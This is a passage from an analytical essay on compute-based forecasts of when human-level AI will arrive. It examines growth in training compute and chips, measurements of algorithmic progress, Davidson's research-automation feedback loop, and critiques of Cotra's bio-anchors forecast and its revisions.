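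### Kurzweil's successive technologies and Modis's S-curves

Kurzweil and Modis had a similar argument two decades earlier. Kurzweil accepted that growth in any one technology levels off, but argued that when one computing technology reaches its limits, another replaces it. Electromechanical calculators gave way to relays, then vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, and computing power per dollar kept rising exponentially throughout. He expected three-dimensional circuits to come next. Modis replied that no natural process grows exponentially forever, and that the combined curve would also level off, forming one large S.

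Past data can't easily decide between them. A standard S-curve with ceiling *M* is

N(t) = M / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

where *r* is the early growth rate and *t₀* is the time at which the curve reaches half its ceiling. Well before *t₀* it is almost identical to an exponential. When the curve has reached a fraction *f* of its ceiling, the exponential is higher by a factor of 1/(1 − f). At 1% of the ceiling the difference is 1%, and at 10% it is 11%, which is far smaller than the errors in estimates of training compute. A quantity that begins by growing fivefold a year goes from 1% to 50% of its ceiling in less than three years. A smooth exponential record is therefore little evidence that a ceiling is far away.

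The record so far favours Kurzweil on computing power per dollar. Genewein and colleagues put its growth at about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, and the latest figure of 1.49 shows no slowdown. The one-off improvements that Dettmers lists also look like Kurzweil's succession of technologies on a smaller scale, though Dettmers sees nothing coming next. Modis is clearly right about spending, because the size of the economy limits it.

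### Projections to 2030

The table starts from 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP at the end of 2026 and applies different combinations of limits from then on. The 70% in the third row is the recent yearly growth in investment by the largest cloud companies.

| What happens after 2026 | Growth per year | Largest run at the end of 2030 | Time to grow 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three factors keep growing | 5.2× | 4 × 10³⁰ FLOP | 4 years |
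| Runs stop getting longer | 3.7× | 10³⁰ FLOP | 5 years |
| Runs stop getting longer, and spending on chips grows by 70% a year | 2.5× | 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 7 years |
| Only chips improve | 1.49× | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 17 years |
| Nothing improves | 1× | 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP | Never |

The most plausible path is probably close to the second row until about 2028 and then close to the third, as developers run out of chips to take over from other users. The last row would require both that Dettmers is right about chips and that investors stop increasing their spending. Even the first row does not reach 10³¹ FLOP, the median of Cotra's short-horizon anchor, by the end of 2030, so anyone who expects that anchor to be met by then has to rely on better methods.

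### A model of a slowdown

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how much slower growth in computing power would delay AI's abilities. They measured ability by METR's time horizon, the length of task AI can complete, and made these assumptions:

1. The time horizon depends only on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods.
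2. Methods improve through experiments, and computing power is the only thing that limits how many experiments researchers can run.
3. Companies divide their computing power between training and experiments in constant proportions.
4. The time horizon is a power of effective compute, so multiplying effective compute by ten always multiplies the time horizon by the same factor.

Under these assumptions, less computing power slows progress twice, through smaller training runs and through fewer experiments. The result is a simple rule:

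future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth / past compute growth)

If the growth rate of computing power halves, so does the growth rate of the time horizon. A horizon that doubled every 7 months would then double every 14 months.

Whitfill and colleagues tested the fourth assumption on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family differ in size but use nearly the same methods, so differences in ability should come from training compute alone. On logarithmic scales, the relationship between training compute and time horizon was close to a straight line over about four orders of magnitude, with similar slopes for both families. A single slope explained 91% of the variation left after accounting for differences between models and benchmarks, and 95% after a correction for how efficiently each model divided its compute between size and data.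 The line flattened somewhat for the largest models. Whitfill and colleagues inferred most time horizons from other benchmarks, and they don't consider the test decisive.

The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its spending, which imply that growth in computing power will stay near its historical rate until about 2028 and then slow. Because of this slowdown, AI is projected to reach 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029 on tasks that take a person a month. The projected delay for 80% reliability is seven years.

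A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the progress towards them happens after it begins. Suppose the time horizon doubles every 7 months for two years and every 14 months after that. A milestone five doublings away arrives after 46 months instead of 35, a delay of 11 months. One ten doublings away arrives after 116 months instead of 70, a delay of almost four years.

Past trends can't show that computing power drives the time horizon, because any two quantities that grow exponentially will appear to move together. The causal claim comes from the model's assumptions, and the most doubtful is that only computing power limits research. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add researchers' labour to the model and find that the rule still holds if labour and computing power grow at similar rates. But if AI takes over much of the research, labour could grow far faster than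 computing power, and better methods would make up for some of the shortfall in chips.

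## Allowing for better software

Better methods can make up for a shortage of chips, so a hardware-based timeline needs an estimate of how fast methods improve. Forecasters have disagreed about whether methods or hardware determine how fast AI advances.

### Whether machines or methods set the pace

Moravec argued that AI improves as fast as its researchers get faster computers. Progress was slow from 1960 to 1990, he said, because AI programs kept running at about 1 MIPS. Computers in general became 100,000 times as powerful over that period, but AI budgets shrank and more groups shared them. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs began to read print, recognise speech and drive across the country. Computer chess had faster machines even before 1990, because computer companies lent it their best ones, and it improved throughout.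 Moravec attributed this improvement to a few good ideas, stored openings and endgames, and especially a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences a program could examine.

In 2010, by contrast, Chalmers concluded from the history of AI that software was the biggest bottleneck, because nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He therefore thought hardware trends were a poor guide to when human-level AI would arrive.

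Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, is the best test of both views. Barnett and colleagues infer from Nvidia's revenue that the computing power needed to train a model as good as GPT-4 became available only around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. If new methods always arrive within two years of the hardware they need, Moravec is right and a hardware benchmark is a good guide.

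The GPT-4 example assumes the methods of 2022. If better methods cut the computing power needed to train a language model by a factor of three each year, a common estimate, training GPT-4 with the methods of 2020 would have taken nine times as much. The chips of 2020 were enough only with the methods of 2022, so OpenAI may have been waiting for better chips, better methods or both.

Other fields suggest that both hardware and algorithms matter. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, cite a 2013 review by Grace of areas including chess, Go and physics simulation, which found that gains from better algorithms were roughly 50–100% as large as gains from hardware. Grace considered this estimate optimistic, since people tend to study problems on which progress has been fast.

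The available hardware also affects which methods are worth trying. Moravec wrote that programs for reading print used hand-made detectors for parts of letters when computers ran at 10 MIPS, and that programs that learned typefaces from examples appeared once computers passed 100 MIPS. Anson Ho similarly argues in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that training a language model to reason at length would probably have been wasted on one as small as GPT-2, but became very valuable for much larger models.

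Chalmers was right that hardware alone isn't enough, as Fugaku illustrates. But he treated the search for algorithms as separate from hardware. Moravec's view has been the better guide since 2010, because deep learning researchers have needed large machines to find out which algorithms work.

### Hardware overhang

A *hardware overhang* exists when computers are already powerful enough for some ability but nobody has the method. If the machines arrive in year *H* and the method in year *M*, the ability arrives in whichever year is later:

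T = max(H, M)

With an overhang, the hardware benchmark gives the earliest possible date and says little about the actual one.

Suppose someone discovered a method that learns as efficiently as a person. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, growing up takes 10²⁴ FLOP. The Colossus 2 data centre could perform that many in under an hour at 20% utilisation. With enough memory, it could then run about 300,000 copies of the trained system at the speed of a human brain. The hardware overhang would have been building up for years, and human-level AI would arrive suddenly and in large numbers.

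Nobody can measure an overhang like this in advance, because nobody knows how much computing power an undiscovered method needs. GPT-4 shows only that the wait was short for one ability, which was reached with a method close to those already in use.

### Measuring progress on a fixed task

*Algorithmic progress* is improvement in methods so that they reach the same result with less computing power. Researchers measure it by fixing a level of performance and recording how much training compute each year's best method needs to reach it.

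Hernandez and Brown measured how much computation later networks needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the network that started the deep learning boom in 2012. AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label for 79.1% of the test photographs in ImageNet. They retrained later networks, stopped each one when it reached that accuracy, and multiplied the operations per image by the number of images used in training. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, because it made 22 times fewer passes through the photographs and each pass took half as many operations. The computation required halved about every 16 months, which is a 1.7-fold gain in efficiency per year.

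The result is sensitive to small choices. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its designers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. Changing how quickly the later networks adjusted their parameters often altered their measured efficiency by a factor of two to four.

Progress also varied greatly between tasks. In translation, the computing power needed to match a 2014 system fell 61-fold in three years, halving about every six months. Hernandez and Brown thought that their image figure probably understated progress at the frontier. Such a measurement starts only when a system first reaches the chosen level, so it misses the advance that made the level reachable. They guessed that simply enlarging an early game-playing program until it matched AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, could have taken 1,000 times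 AlphaGo's computing power.

### Measuring progress in language models

Language models are harder to study because companies often keep their training compute secret and benchmarks soon become too easy. In 2024 Ho and colleagues fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models and estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance fell threefold a year, or about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Their method assumed that all developers had equally good software at any given time. Ho now concedes that this is false, and that correcting for it could make the estimated rate of improvement up to nine times slower.

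The rate of software progress is less certain than the agreement between some estimates suggests. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, compares three estimates whose halving times all lie between six and eight months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used families of similar models to estimate how much ability improves with computing power, and attributed the rest of the improvement to better methods. One family implied a gain of fivefold a year, with a range of 2 to 10, and another implied fourfold, with a range of 1 to 10.

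Ho's own best guess is that efficiency grows tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. This includes gains from *post-training*, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions or reason through problems. But he finds the figure hard to explain. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so tenfold progress each year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient, even though their designs are fairly similar.

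Better training data probably explains part of this. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author, combined model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public data sets from the same years and trained small models on the combinations. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data cut the compute needed 12-fold, and better designs cut it 3.7-fold. Together they improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, well short of the 44-fold that multiplying the separate gains would give. Larger models may benefit less from carefully chosen data because they have room to learn from almost anything. The data sets were also mostly selections from the same web pages, and developers can't keep improving a selection for ever.

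Developers often train a small model on the answers of a larger one, and studies usually count only the small model's computation. DistilBERT, for example, kept 97% of the ability of the language model it learned from, using 3% of the training compute. This saves computation for anyone who already has the larger model, but it doesn't reduce the computation needed to reach a new level of ability for the first time.

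### Gains that depend on scale

Some improvements save the same proportion of computing power at every size, while others save more as models grow. Suppose a model's avoidable error falls in proportion to C^(−a) with an old method and C^(−b) with a new one, where *C* is training compute and *b* is larger than *a*. To match the old method, the new one needs computing power proportional to C^(a/b), so its gain grows in proportion to

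C^(1 − a/b)

If *a* is three-quarters of *b*, using 10,000 times as much computing power raises the gain tenfold without any new idea.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found evidence of this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes text one piece at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Undoing four of the main changes made to transformers since 2017 had almost no effect on how the models improved with scale. In small models, all the innovations they tested or found in the literature added up to a gain of less than 100-fold.

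They then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical amount for a notable model of 2023. The transformer contributed a factor of 352, a better balance between model size and data 3.7, and everything else 2.6, which multiply to about 3,360. The first two account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. This is the most direct explanation of why measured progress has been so fast, but it rests on models with fewer than 30 million parameters. Ho points out that the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. He also notes that AI improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

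The measured rate of software progress also depends on which model is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger transformers that all use one further improvement, which doubles efficiency at every size. The series appears to become 63% more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, but it doesn't improve after the first doubling when compared with ordinary transformers.

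| What was measured | Period | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition (Hernandez and Brown) | 2012–2019 | 1.7× | – |
| Translation (Hernandez and Brown) | 2014–2017 | 4× | – |
| Language models, statistical fit (Ho and colleagues) | 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Language models, extrapolated from experiments (Gundlach and colleagues) | 2012–2023 | 2.1× | – |
| Small language models, designs and data (Dwarkesh) | 2019–2025 | 1.57× | 1.49× to 1.65× |
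| Language models, best guess with post-training (Epoch AI) | Recent | 10× | 2× to 50× |

A forecaster who expects growth in computing power to slow has to decide whether algorithmic progress will slow with it. Suppose training compute has grown fivefold a year and methods have improved threefold a year, so effective compute has grown 15-fold a year. If growth in training compute drops to 2.5-fold and methods keep improving threefold, effective compute grows 7.5-fold a year. If the improvement in methods depends entirely on scale, it also slows, to about 1.9-fold, and effective compute grows only 4.7-fold a year. After four years, the two estimates of effective compute differ by a factor of nearly seven.

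### Why Cotra's rate was too slow

Cotra took her rate of algorithmic progress mainly from Hernandez and Brown's image study. She also used a colleague's summary of Grace's review, which put the halving time at 13 to 36 months. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, she wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her model.

She then chose slower rates than the image study implied. She assumed the required computing power would halve every two years for the medium-horizon, long-horizon and evolution anchors, every three years for the short-horizon and genome anchors, and every three and a half years for the lifetime anchor. She also capped the total gain, for example at a factor of 1,000 for the medium horizon. She reasoned that researchers can work directly on an image benchmark, but nobody could do that for a transformative model that didn't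 yet exist. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement.

These were sensible reasons for caution, but some of the evidence pointed to faster progress. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task, and researchers had already found the most obvious ways to reduce the computation it required. The same study reported much faster gains in translation, which was closer to the language models that later led the field. Improvements aimed at predicting text also helped with many other tasks.

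Cotra's rate for the medium horizon, which halves the requirement every two years, is a gain of 1.41-fold a year. This is below even the 1.57-fold that Patel's experiment found in tiny models. From 2020 to 2026, Cotra's rate gives an eightfold gain, while threefold a year gives about 730-fold. At the faster rate, better methods would already have produced nearly all of the thousandfold gain she set as the limit for the whole century. Her slow rate was a main reason her forecast date was too late.

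### Davidson's feedback loop

Cotra's model also left out AI's own contribution to research. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, extended it with a loop that repeats at every step of a simulation:

1. Multiply the quality of software, the computing power per dollar and the money spent to get the effective compute of the largest training run.
2. Use this to find the share of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, that AI can do.
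3. Let AI take over those tasks in research and in the wider economy.
4. Calculate how much faster software, chips and spending then improve, and start again.

In his central case, AI can do 20% of tasks at 10³² effective FLOP, measured by 2020 methods, and all of them at 10³⁶.

Suppose AI takes over half of all research tasks. People can then concentrate on the other half, which doubles output if AI keeps up with them. AI can also do far more of its own half than people did, but the tasks left to people limit how much this helps. Davidson guessed that it could add at most another factor of four. For a share *x* of tasks, the speed of research rises by a factor between

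1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)³

which is 2 to 8 for half the tasks, and 4 to 64 for three-quarters.

Whether the loop keeps accelerating depends on how quickly software improvements get harder to find. Suppose AI does all the research, the number of chips stays fixed, and each doubling of total research to date doubles software efficiency *r* times. Each doubling of research then takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the last. Davidson estimated *r* at about 1.25, so each doubling would take 16% less time. If *r* were 0.5, each would take 41% longer, and the loop would slow down.

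Davidson also included limits that apply however many AI researchers are available, since hardware research needs equipment and software research needs computing power for experiments. Even with these limits, he found that automation would make the time between AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them about 2.5 times shorter. This speedup, together with higher spending and the use of large amounts of computing power to run AI, gave him a median date of 2043, compared with Cotra's 2053. He kept her assumption that software efficiency doubled only every two and a half years, and calculated that a faster rate would bring the date forward by another two to five years.

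Later evidence about *r* is mixed. Faster algorithmic progress implies a higher *r*, but if much of that progress came from training larger models, researchers contributed less to it and *r* is lower. Ho thinks the second effect makes a runaway loop less likely than he once believed, though still possible. Data is another constraint, since AI may need millions of examples of people doing each job. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that collecting these examples would slow the loop but not stop it.

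### AI's contribution to AI research in 2026

AI agents now do some of the research that improves AI. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models.

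Using 46% as *x* in Davidson's formula would be a mistake, because the figure covers only tasks that researchers chose to give to agents. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) notes OpenAI's warning that this selection may have changed as the models improved. By October, agents worked 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher every day, but the amount of work they do is no better a measure, because an agent can spend a day on something of little value.

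A survey of 101 OpenAI research staff gives a more useful, though rough, estimate. The median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep their agents for three months. If a team with agents and 60% of its people does as much as a full team without agents, the agents multiply each person's output by about 1.7. Davidson's lower formula gives the same figure when AI does 40% of the work. But the answers were hypothetical, and a team can lose people for three months more easily than for good.

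Faster work has not yet produced an equally clear jump in results. OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, while Epoch AI estimates that the field has gained 14 points a year since late 2024. The difference is small and may come from the choice of models and dates. Experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI also reached a record in August, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), but the rise coincided with increases in both computing power and the use of agents. These figures suggest a moderate acceleration at most.

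The limits Davidson described are also visible. Help Net Security reports that hard-to-automate tasks could slow progress as they take up more of researchers' time, and that computing power could become more of a constraint as other obstacles disappear. OpenAI's researchers credited people with most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, although one said that an agent had suggested important ones. In Davidson's formula, automating half of research at least doubles its speed, and automating 90% makes it at least ten times as fast. Most of the possible acceleration therefore depends on automating work that people still do better, such as deciding which ideas to test.

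## Turning the estimates into a range of dates

A hardware-based timeline turns the estimates of training compute, chips and methods into a date by dividing a distance by a speed. The distance, *G*, is the number of orders of magnitude between the effective compute of the largest training run so far and the amount that human-level AI needs. If effective compute grows by a factor of *g* a year, the wait in years is

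T = G / log₁₀ g

The logarithm converts yearly growth into orders of magnitude. Tenfold growth closes one order of magnitude a year, and twofold growth closes 0.3.

Alexander's review on Astral Codex Ten puts the gap in Cotra's forecast at twelve orders of magnitude in 2020. Cotra expected spending on the largest training run to grow 1.4-fold a year, computing power per dollar 1.3-fold and the efficiency of methods 1.3-fold. Together, these would increase effective compute about 2.4-fold, or 0.374 orders of magnitude, a year. Closing the gap would take 12 / 0.374, or about 32 years, which gives 2052. Later measurements put annual growth at 3.6-fold for training compute and threefold for the efficiency of methods, or about 10.7-fold (1.03 orders of magnitude) together. At that rate, closing the gap would take 12 / 1.03, or just under 12 years, which gives 2032.

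The exact match with Cotra's published median is partly luck, because her model ran the calculation separately for each anchor and limited how far methods could improve. Treating each of her anchors as a single point gives a gap of about eleven orders of magnitude from GPT-3, and dates of 2049 and 2031. The measured rates are also still changing. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, compute and better methods together give 15-fold growth a year, and a gap of twelve orders of magnitude closes in 2030.

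It is easy to overestimate how much a higher growth factor shortens the wait. Growth of 10.7-fold a year closes orders of magnitude 2.75 times as fast as growth of 2.4-fold, so the wait shrinks by a factor of 2.75, even though 10.7 is about four and a half times 2.4. Another common mistake is to count better methods twice, by lowering the requirement to reflect the methods of 2026 and also including all the progress since 2020 in the growth rate.

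The formula gives the year in which somebody could afford the training run. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022), Hobbhahn guessed that it would take up to four more years for developers to engineer and train the system and for it to transform the economy.

### How errors in the inputs move the date

Nobody knows the gap to within an order of magnitude. The table shows how the date changes, counting from 2020, if the gap is nine or fifteen orders of magnitude instead of twelve.

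| Yearly growth of effective compute | Gap of 9 | Gap of 12 | Gap of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4× (Cotra's rates) | 2044 | 2052 | 2060 |
| 5× | 2033 | 2037 | 2041 |
| 10.7× (measured later) | 2029 | 2032 | 2035 |

An error of three orders of magnitude in the training requirement moves the date by eight years at the slow rate and by three at the fast one, so uncertainty about the biology matters less when growth is faster. If the brain performs 10¹⁷ FLOP/s instead of 10¹⁵, the training requirement in Cotra's formula rises by about 3.6 orders of magnitude, because a larger model also needs more data. That delays the date by almost ten years at the slow rate and by three and a half at the fast one.

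An error in the growth rate, by contrast, changes the wait in proportion to its length. If growth is 10% slower than the forecaster thinks, a 32-year wait becomes about 36 years, and a 12-year wait becomes about 13.

### When growth slows midway

Constant growth is a simplification, and the limits on spending and run length make it a poor one beyond the next few years. If effective compute grows by *r₁* orders of magnitude a year for the first *t₁* years and by *r₂* after that, the wait becomes

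T = t₁ + (G − r₁t₁) / r₂

Suppose growth is 10.7-fold a year from 2020 to 2028. That covers 8.2 of the original twelve orders of magnitude, leaving 3.8. The next table gives the date when the remainder would be covered at several rates of growth after 2028. The 7.5-fold and 4.7-fold rates come from the earlier example of slower growth in training compute. The 7.5-fold rate assumes that methods keep improving at the same pace, and the 4.7-fold rate assumes that they slow down too.

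| Yearly growth after 2028 | Gap of 12 | Gap of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 10.7× (no slowdown) | 2032 | 2035 |
| 7.5× | 2032 | 2036 |
| 4.7× | 2034 | 2038 |
| 2.4× | 2038 | 2046 |
| 1.49× (only chips improve) | 2050 | 2067 |

A moderate slowdown barely changes the date if the gap is twelve, because most of the gap is already closed by 2028. A severe slowdown delays the date by almost two decades, or by more than three if the gap is fifteen. Slowdowns therefore make the late dates in a forecast much later but leave the early dates where they were.

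### When computing power is not enough

The formula always produces a date, even if no amount of computing power would produce human-level AI with any method people are likely to find. Developers might be unable to collect training data for some essential kind of work, for example. A forecaster can allow for this by setting aside a probability *q* that computing power is not enough. If F(t) is the chance that available compute has passed the requirement by year *t*, the chance that human-level AI is within reach is

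P(t) = (1 − q) × F(t)

Suppose the gap in 2020 has a bell-shaped distribution with a mean of twelve and a standard deviation of three, so it has about a two-thirds chance of lying between nine and fifteen. Suppose also that effective compute grows 10.7-fold every year.

| | By 2030 | By 2032 | By 2035 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power is certainly enough | 28% | 55% | 87% | nearly 100% |
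| 20% chance that it is not | 23% | 44% | 70% | 80% |

Setting aside 20% delays the median by less than a year but greatly changes the later figures. If *q* is above 50%, the forecast has no median date, and any median quoted for it leaves out the reserve.

The reserve should also grow as years pass without human-level AI. In this example, if human-level AI had not arrived by 2035, the probability that computing power is not enough would rise from 20% to 67%, because most of the arrival dates the model considered likely would have passed. By the end of 2026 it would have risen only to 21%, because the model gave human-level AI little chance of arriving by then.

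Cotra kept 10% for the possibility that the requirement is above all her anchors. She didn't try to model outside events that might halt AI research, such as a war or a ban. One reader of her later update warned that if regulation delayed AI by 20 years, forecasts that assumed no such delay would look bad in hindsight. Someone who wants an unconditional date has to add the risk of such events separately.

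### Cotra's dates and her revision

Cotra's 2020 model put the chance of transformative AI at 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and 78% by 2100, according to Epoch AI's table of published forecasts. Other summaries give a median of 2050 or 2053, a difference too small to matter.

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she moved her personal median to about 2040, mainly because she had lowered her standard for what would count as transformative. She had imagined a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. She now thought that automating most of AI research would be enough, because faster AI research would soon produce systems that could do the rest. Such a model could be smaller. It also wouldn't need to learn new skills as efficiently as a person, so developers could train it mostly on short tasks. Both changes reduced *G*. The growth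 of effective compute contributed little to the revision.

A new result about training, however, raised Cotra's estimate of the computing power required. Researchers had found that the best use of computing power was to train smaller models on more data than developers had been using. Cotra had fixed the size of her model by comparison with the brain, so the result meant training it on more data. One reader objected that learning a more efficient way to train a model can't make human-level AI harder to reach, since developers could keep using the old way. The objection is right unless human-level AI requires a model of that particular size, and the main reason to think it does was the analogy with the brain.

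Readers also tested the revised probabilities by converting them to annual hazard rates. She had given about 10% by 2026, 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. These imply hazard rates of about 1.4% a year from 2026 to 2030, 4.4% from 2030 to 2036, 6.3% from 2036 to 2040, and 2.2% from 2040 to 2050. Several readers found the drop after 2040 too steep and the low rate in the late 2020s odd.

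Cotra agreed that more reflection would shift the numbers but defended their general shape. Spending on AI was growing fast from a low base, and she expected that by the 2040s or 2050s developers would be spending tens of billions of dollars on training and struggling to keep increasing it. Her reasoning is sound, but the timing already looks wrong. Anthropic alone spends tens of billions of dollars a year on compute and infrastructure, though not all of it on training. So the years of fastest growth, which have the highest hazard rate, will likely come well before 2040.

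### Davidson's model and Crox's rerun

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that Davidson estimated the training requirement behind his median of 2043 by the same method as Cotra. A commenter on *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* found that the online version of Davidson's model gives 2040 with his best guesses and 2027 with aggressive settings. A forecaster can therefore move the date by 13 years without changing the model's structure.

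In February 2025 John Crox reran the online version with newer inputs and got a date of about 2030 for AI that could do every job in the economy. Alexander's review on Astral Codex Ten presents this as the result of putting Epoch AI's measured growth rates into Davidson's model. Crox's own account is different. He made two changes, and the measured growth rates were only one of them:

| Inputs | Date of full automation |
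|---|---|
| Davidson's best guesses | 2040 |
| Measured growth rates | Late 2034 |
| Lower training requirement | 2032 |
| Both changes | Late 2028 |

Crox lowered the requirement for fully automating AI research to 2 × 10³² effective FLOP, from Davidson's 10³⁶. Crox estimated that the AI systems of late 2024, at about 10²⁷ effective FLOP, could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, and counted up from there using Davidson's guess that going from 1% to 100% would take six orders of magnitude of effective compute. The date formula gives nearly the same answer as the full model. At Crox's growth rate of 12-fold a year, effective compute covers the 5.3 orders of magnitude between the 2024 systems and the requirement in 4.9 years, at the end of 2029. AI's help with research brings that forward to late 2028.

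Crox called this change the more debatable of the two and admitted that the 2.5% was hard to support with data. But starting from 1% instead would raise the requirement to about 5 × 10³², which would add less than five months. The assumption of six orders of magnitude matters more, since assuming eight would add almost two years. The choice of six was a guess about systems that didn't exist yet.

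His headline date of 2030 is the average of three scenarios. The central one reaches full automation in 2027 or 2028, and the conservative one in about 2035. The aggressive one reaches it by the end of 2026, which won't happen because only a few weeks remain. The rerun is also weaker support for hardware benchmarks than it seems, because its requirement is based on a judgment of how much work AI could already do, and no longer on the brain.

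### Which inputs made Cotra's date too late

Alexander thinks that Cotra's model was mostly right but that one bad input, the rate of algorithmic progress, ruined its conclusion. He also writes that Cotra and Davidson expected AI to improve 3.6-fold a year. That looks like a mix-up, because 3.6 is the measured growth of training compute alone. Cotra's three rates multiply to 2.4, and Crox gives about 2.5 for Davidson's original model. At 3.6-fold a year, a gap of twelve orders of magnitude closes in 2042, so Cotra's median would have been ten years earlier than the one she published.

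Correcting her inputs one at a time shows how much each mattered:

| Inputs | Yearly growth | Date |
|---|---|---|
| All of Cotra's rates | 2.4× | 2052 |
| Measured growth of training compute, her rate for methods | 4.7× | 2038 |
| Her growth of training compute, measured rate for methods | 5.5× | 2036 |
| Both measured rates | 10.7× | 2032 |

She underestimated algorithmic progress slightly more than training compute. She expected training compute to grow 1.8-fold a year, but it grew 3.6-fold, partly because training runs got longer, which she left out. On a logarithmic scale, the error in training compute accounts for about 45% of the gap between her overall growth rate and the actual one. Alexander is right that correcting the rate of algorithmic progress would have brought her close to current forecasts, but correcting the growth of training compute would have helped almost as much.

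The blogger nostalgebraist warned that a complicated model like Cotra's can depend on one or two inputs that its author has hardly studied. He mainly criticized the assumption that computers would keep getting cheaper. When he removed all improvement in hardware prices, the chance of transformative AI by 2100 fell from 78% to 34%. Cotra's defenders replied that this removed about seven orders of magnitude of improvement. The 44-point fall is then about six points per order of magnitude, roughly what one should expect from a model that spreads its probability over twenty orders of magnitude.

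That reply is fair, but nostalgebraist's general warning was good. He mentioned algorithmic progress only briefly, as another forecast that Cotra had based on little evidence. Changing the inputs one at a time, as in the table, would have shown in 2020 how much depended on that forecast.

### Using ranges instead of single values

Cotra gave the training requirement a very wide distribution, but she used a single figure for each growth rate. Her final range therefore reflected her uncertainty about biology but not about how fast the industry would move. Hobbhahn argued that the rates should be distributions that change over time.

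A small calculation shows how treating the growth rate as uncertain would have changed the dates. With growth fixed at 2.4-fold and three equally likely gaps of 9, 12 and 15, the possible dates are 2044, 2052 and 2060. If growth is equally likely to be 2.4-fold, 5-fold or 10.7-fold, there are nine equally likely dates, from 2029 to 2060. The median moves from 2052 to 2037, and the chance of a date by 2035 rises from zero to four in nine.

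Barnett, who later co-wrote the determinist essay, made the same criticism in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* (2022), but he thought that correcting the estimates would make the dates later as well as less certain. Cotra had assumed that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years, but recent data suggested about 3.5 years. Barnett gave an 80% chance that her hardware forecasts were too optimistic, and he still thought AI was roughly 10 to 100 years away. If effective compute grew only 1.8-fold a year, for example, a gap of twelve orders of magnitude would not close until 2067.

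One reader replied that more uncertainty also makes very early dates more likely, and that specialised AI chips might improve faster than computers in general. The reader was right about the chips. In the latest measurement, the computing power a dollar buys for AI grows 1.49-fold a year, so its price halves about every 21 months, faster than either Barnett or Cotra expected. Barnett was still right to ask for a range, and a good one would have included both his rate and the measured one.

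Hobbhahn also changed Cotra's inputs. He assumed faster algorithmic progress, a smaller model and less weight on the evolution anchor, and got a median of 2036. More aggressive assumptions gave 2032. His own median in 2022 was later, at 2041, because he added uncertainty by hand for wars, pandemics and anything else the forecasting model omitted. By December 2023 he had moved his median to 2030 or earlier.

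### Whether respectability influenced the answer

Some critics suspect that correcting the rate of algorithmic progress might not have changed the forecast much. If the rate had been higher, Cotra might have adjusted something else until the date looked reasonable. They argue that a person commissioned to write a long report full of equations may sincerely arrive at a conclusion that shocks nobody, and that a forecast of the 2050s was early enough to justify work on AI risk without sounding absurd.

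The model left room for this. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later led the scenario *AI 2027*, recalls going through Cotra's spreadsheet at the time, changing each input to what he thought was right, and getting a median of about 2030. When a critic suggested that his intuition had come before his inputs, he replied that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he accepted that people tend to fit models to what they already believe. Cotra's own revision in 2022, which came mostly from further thought and discussion, also moved in the same direction as opinion around her.

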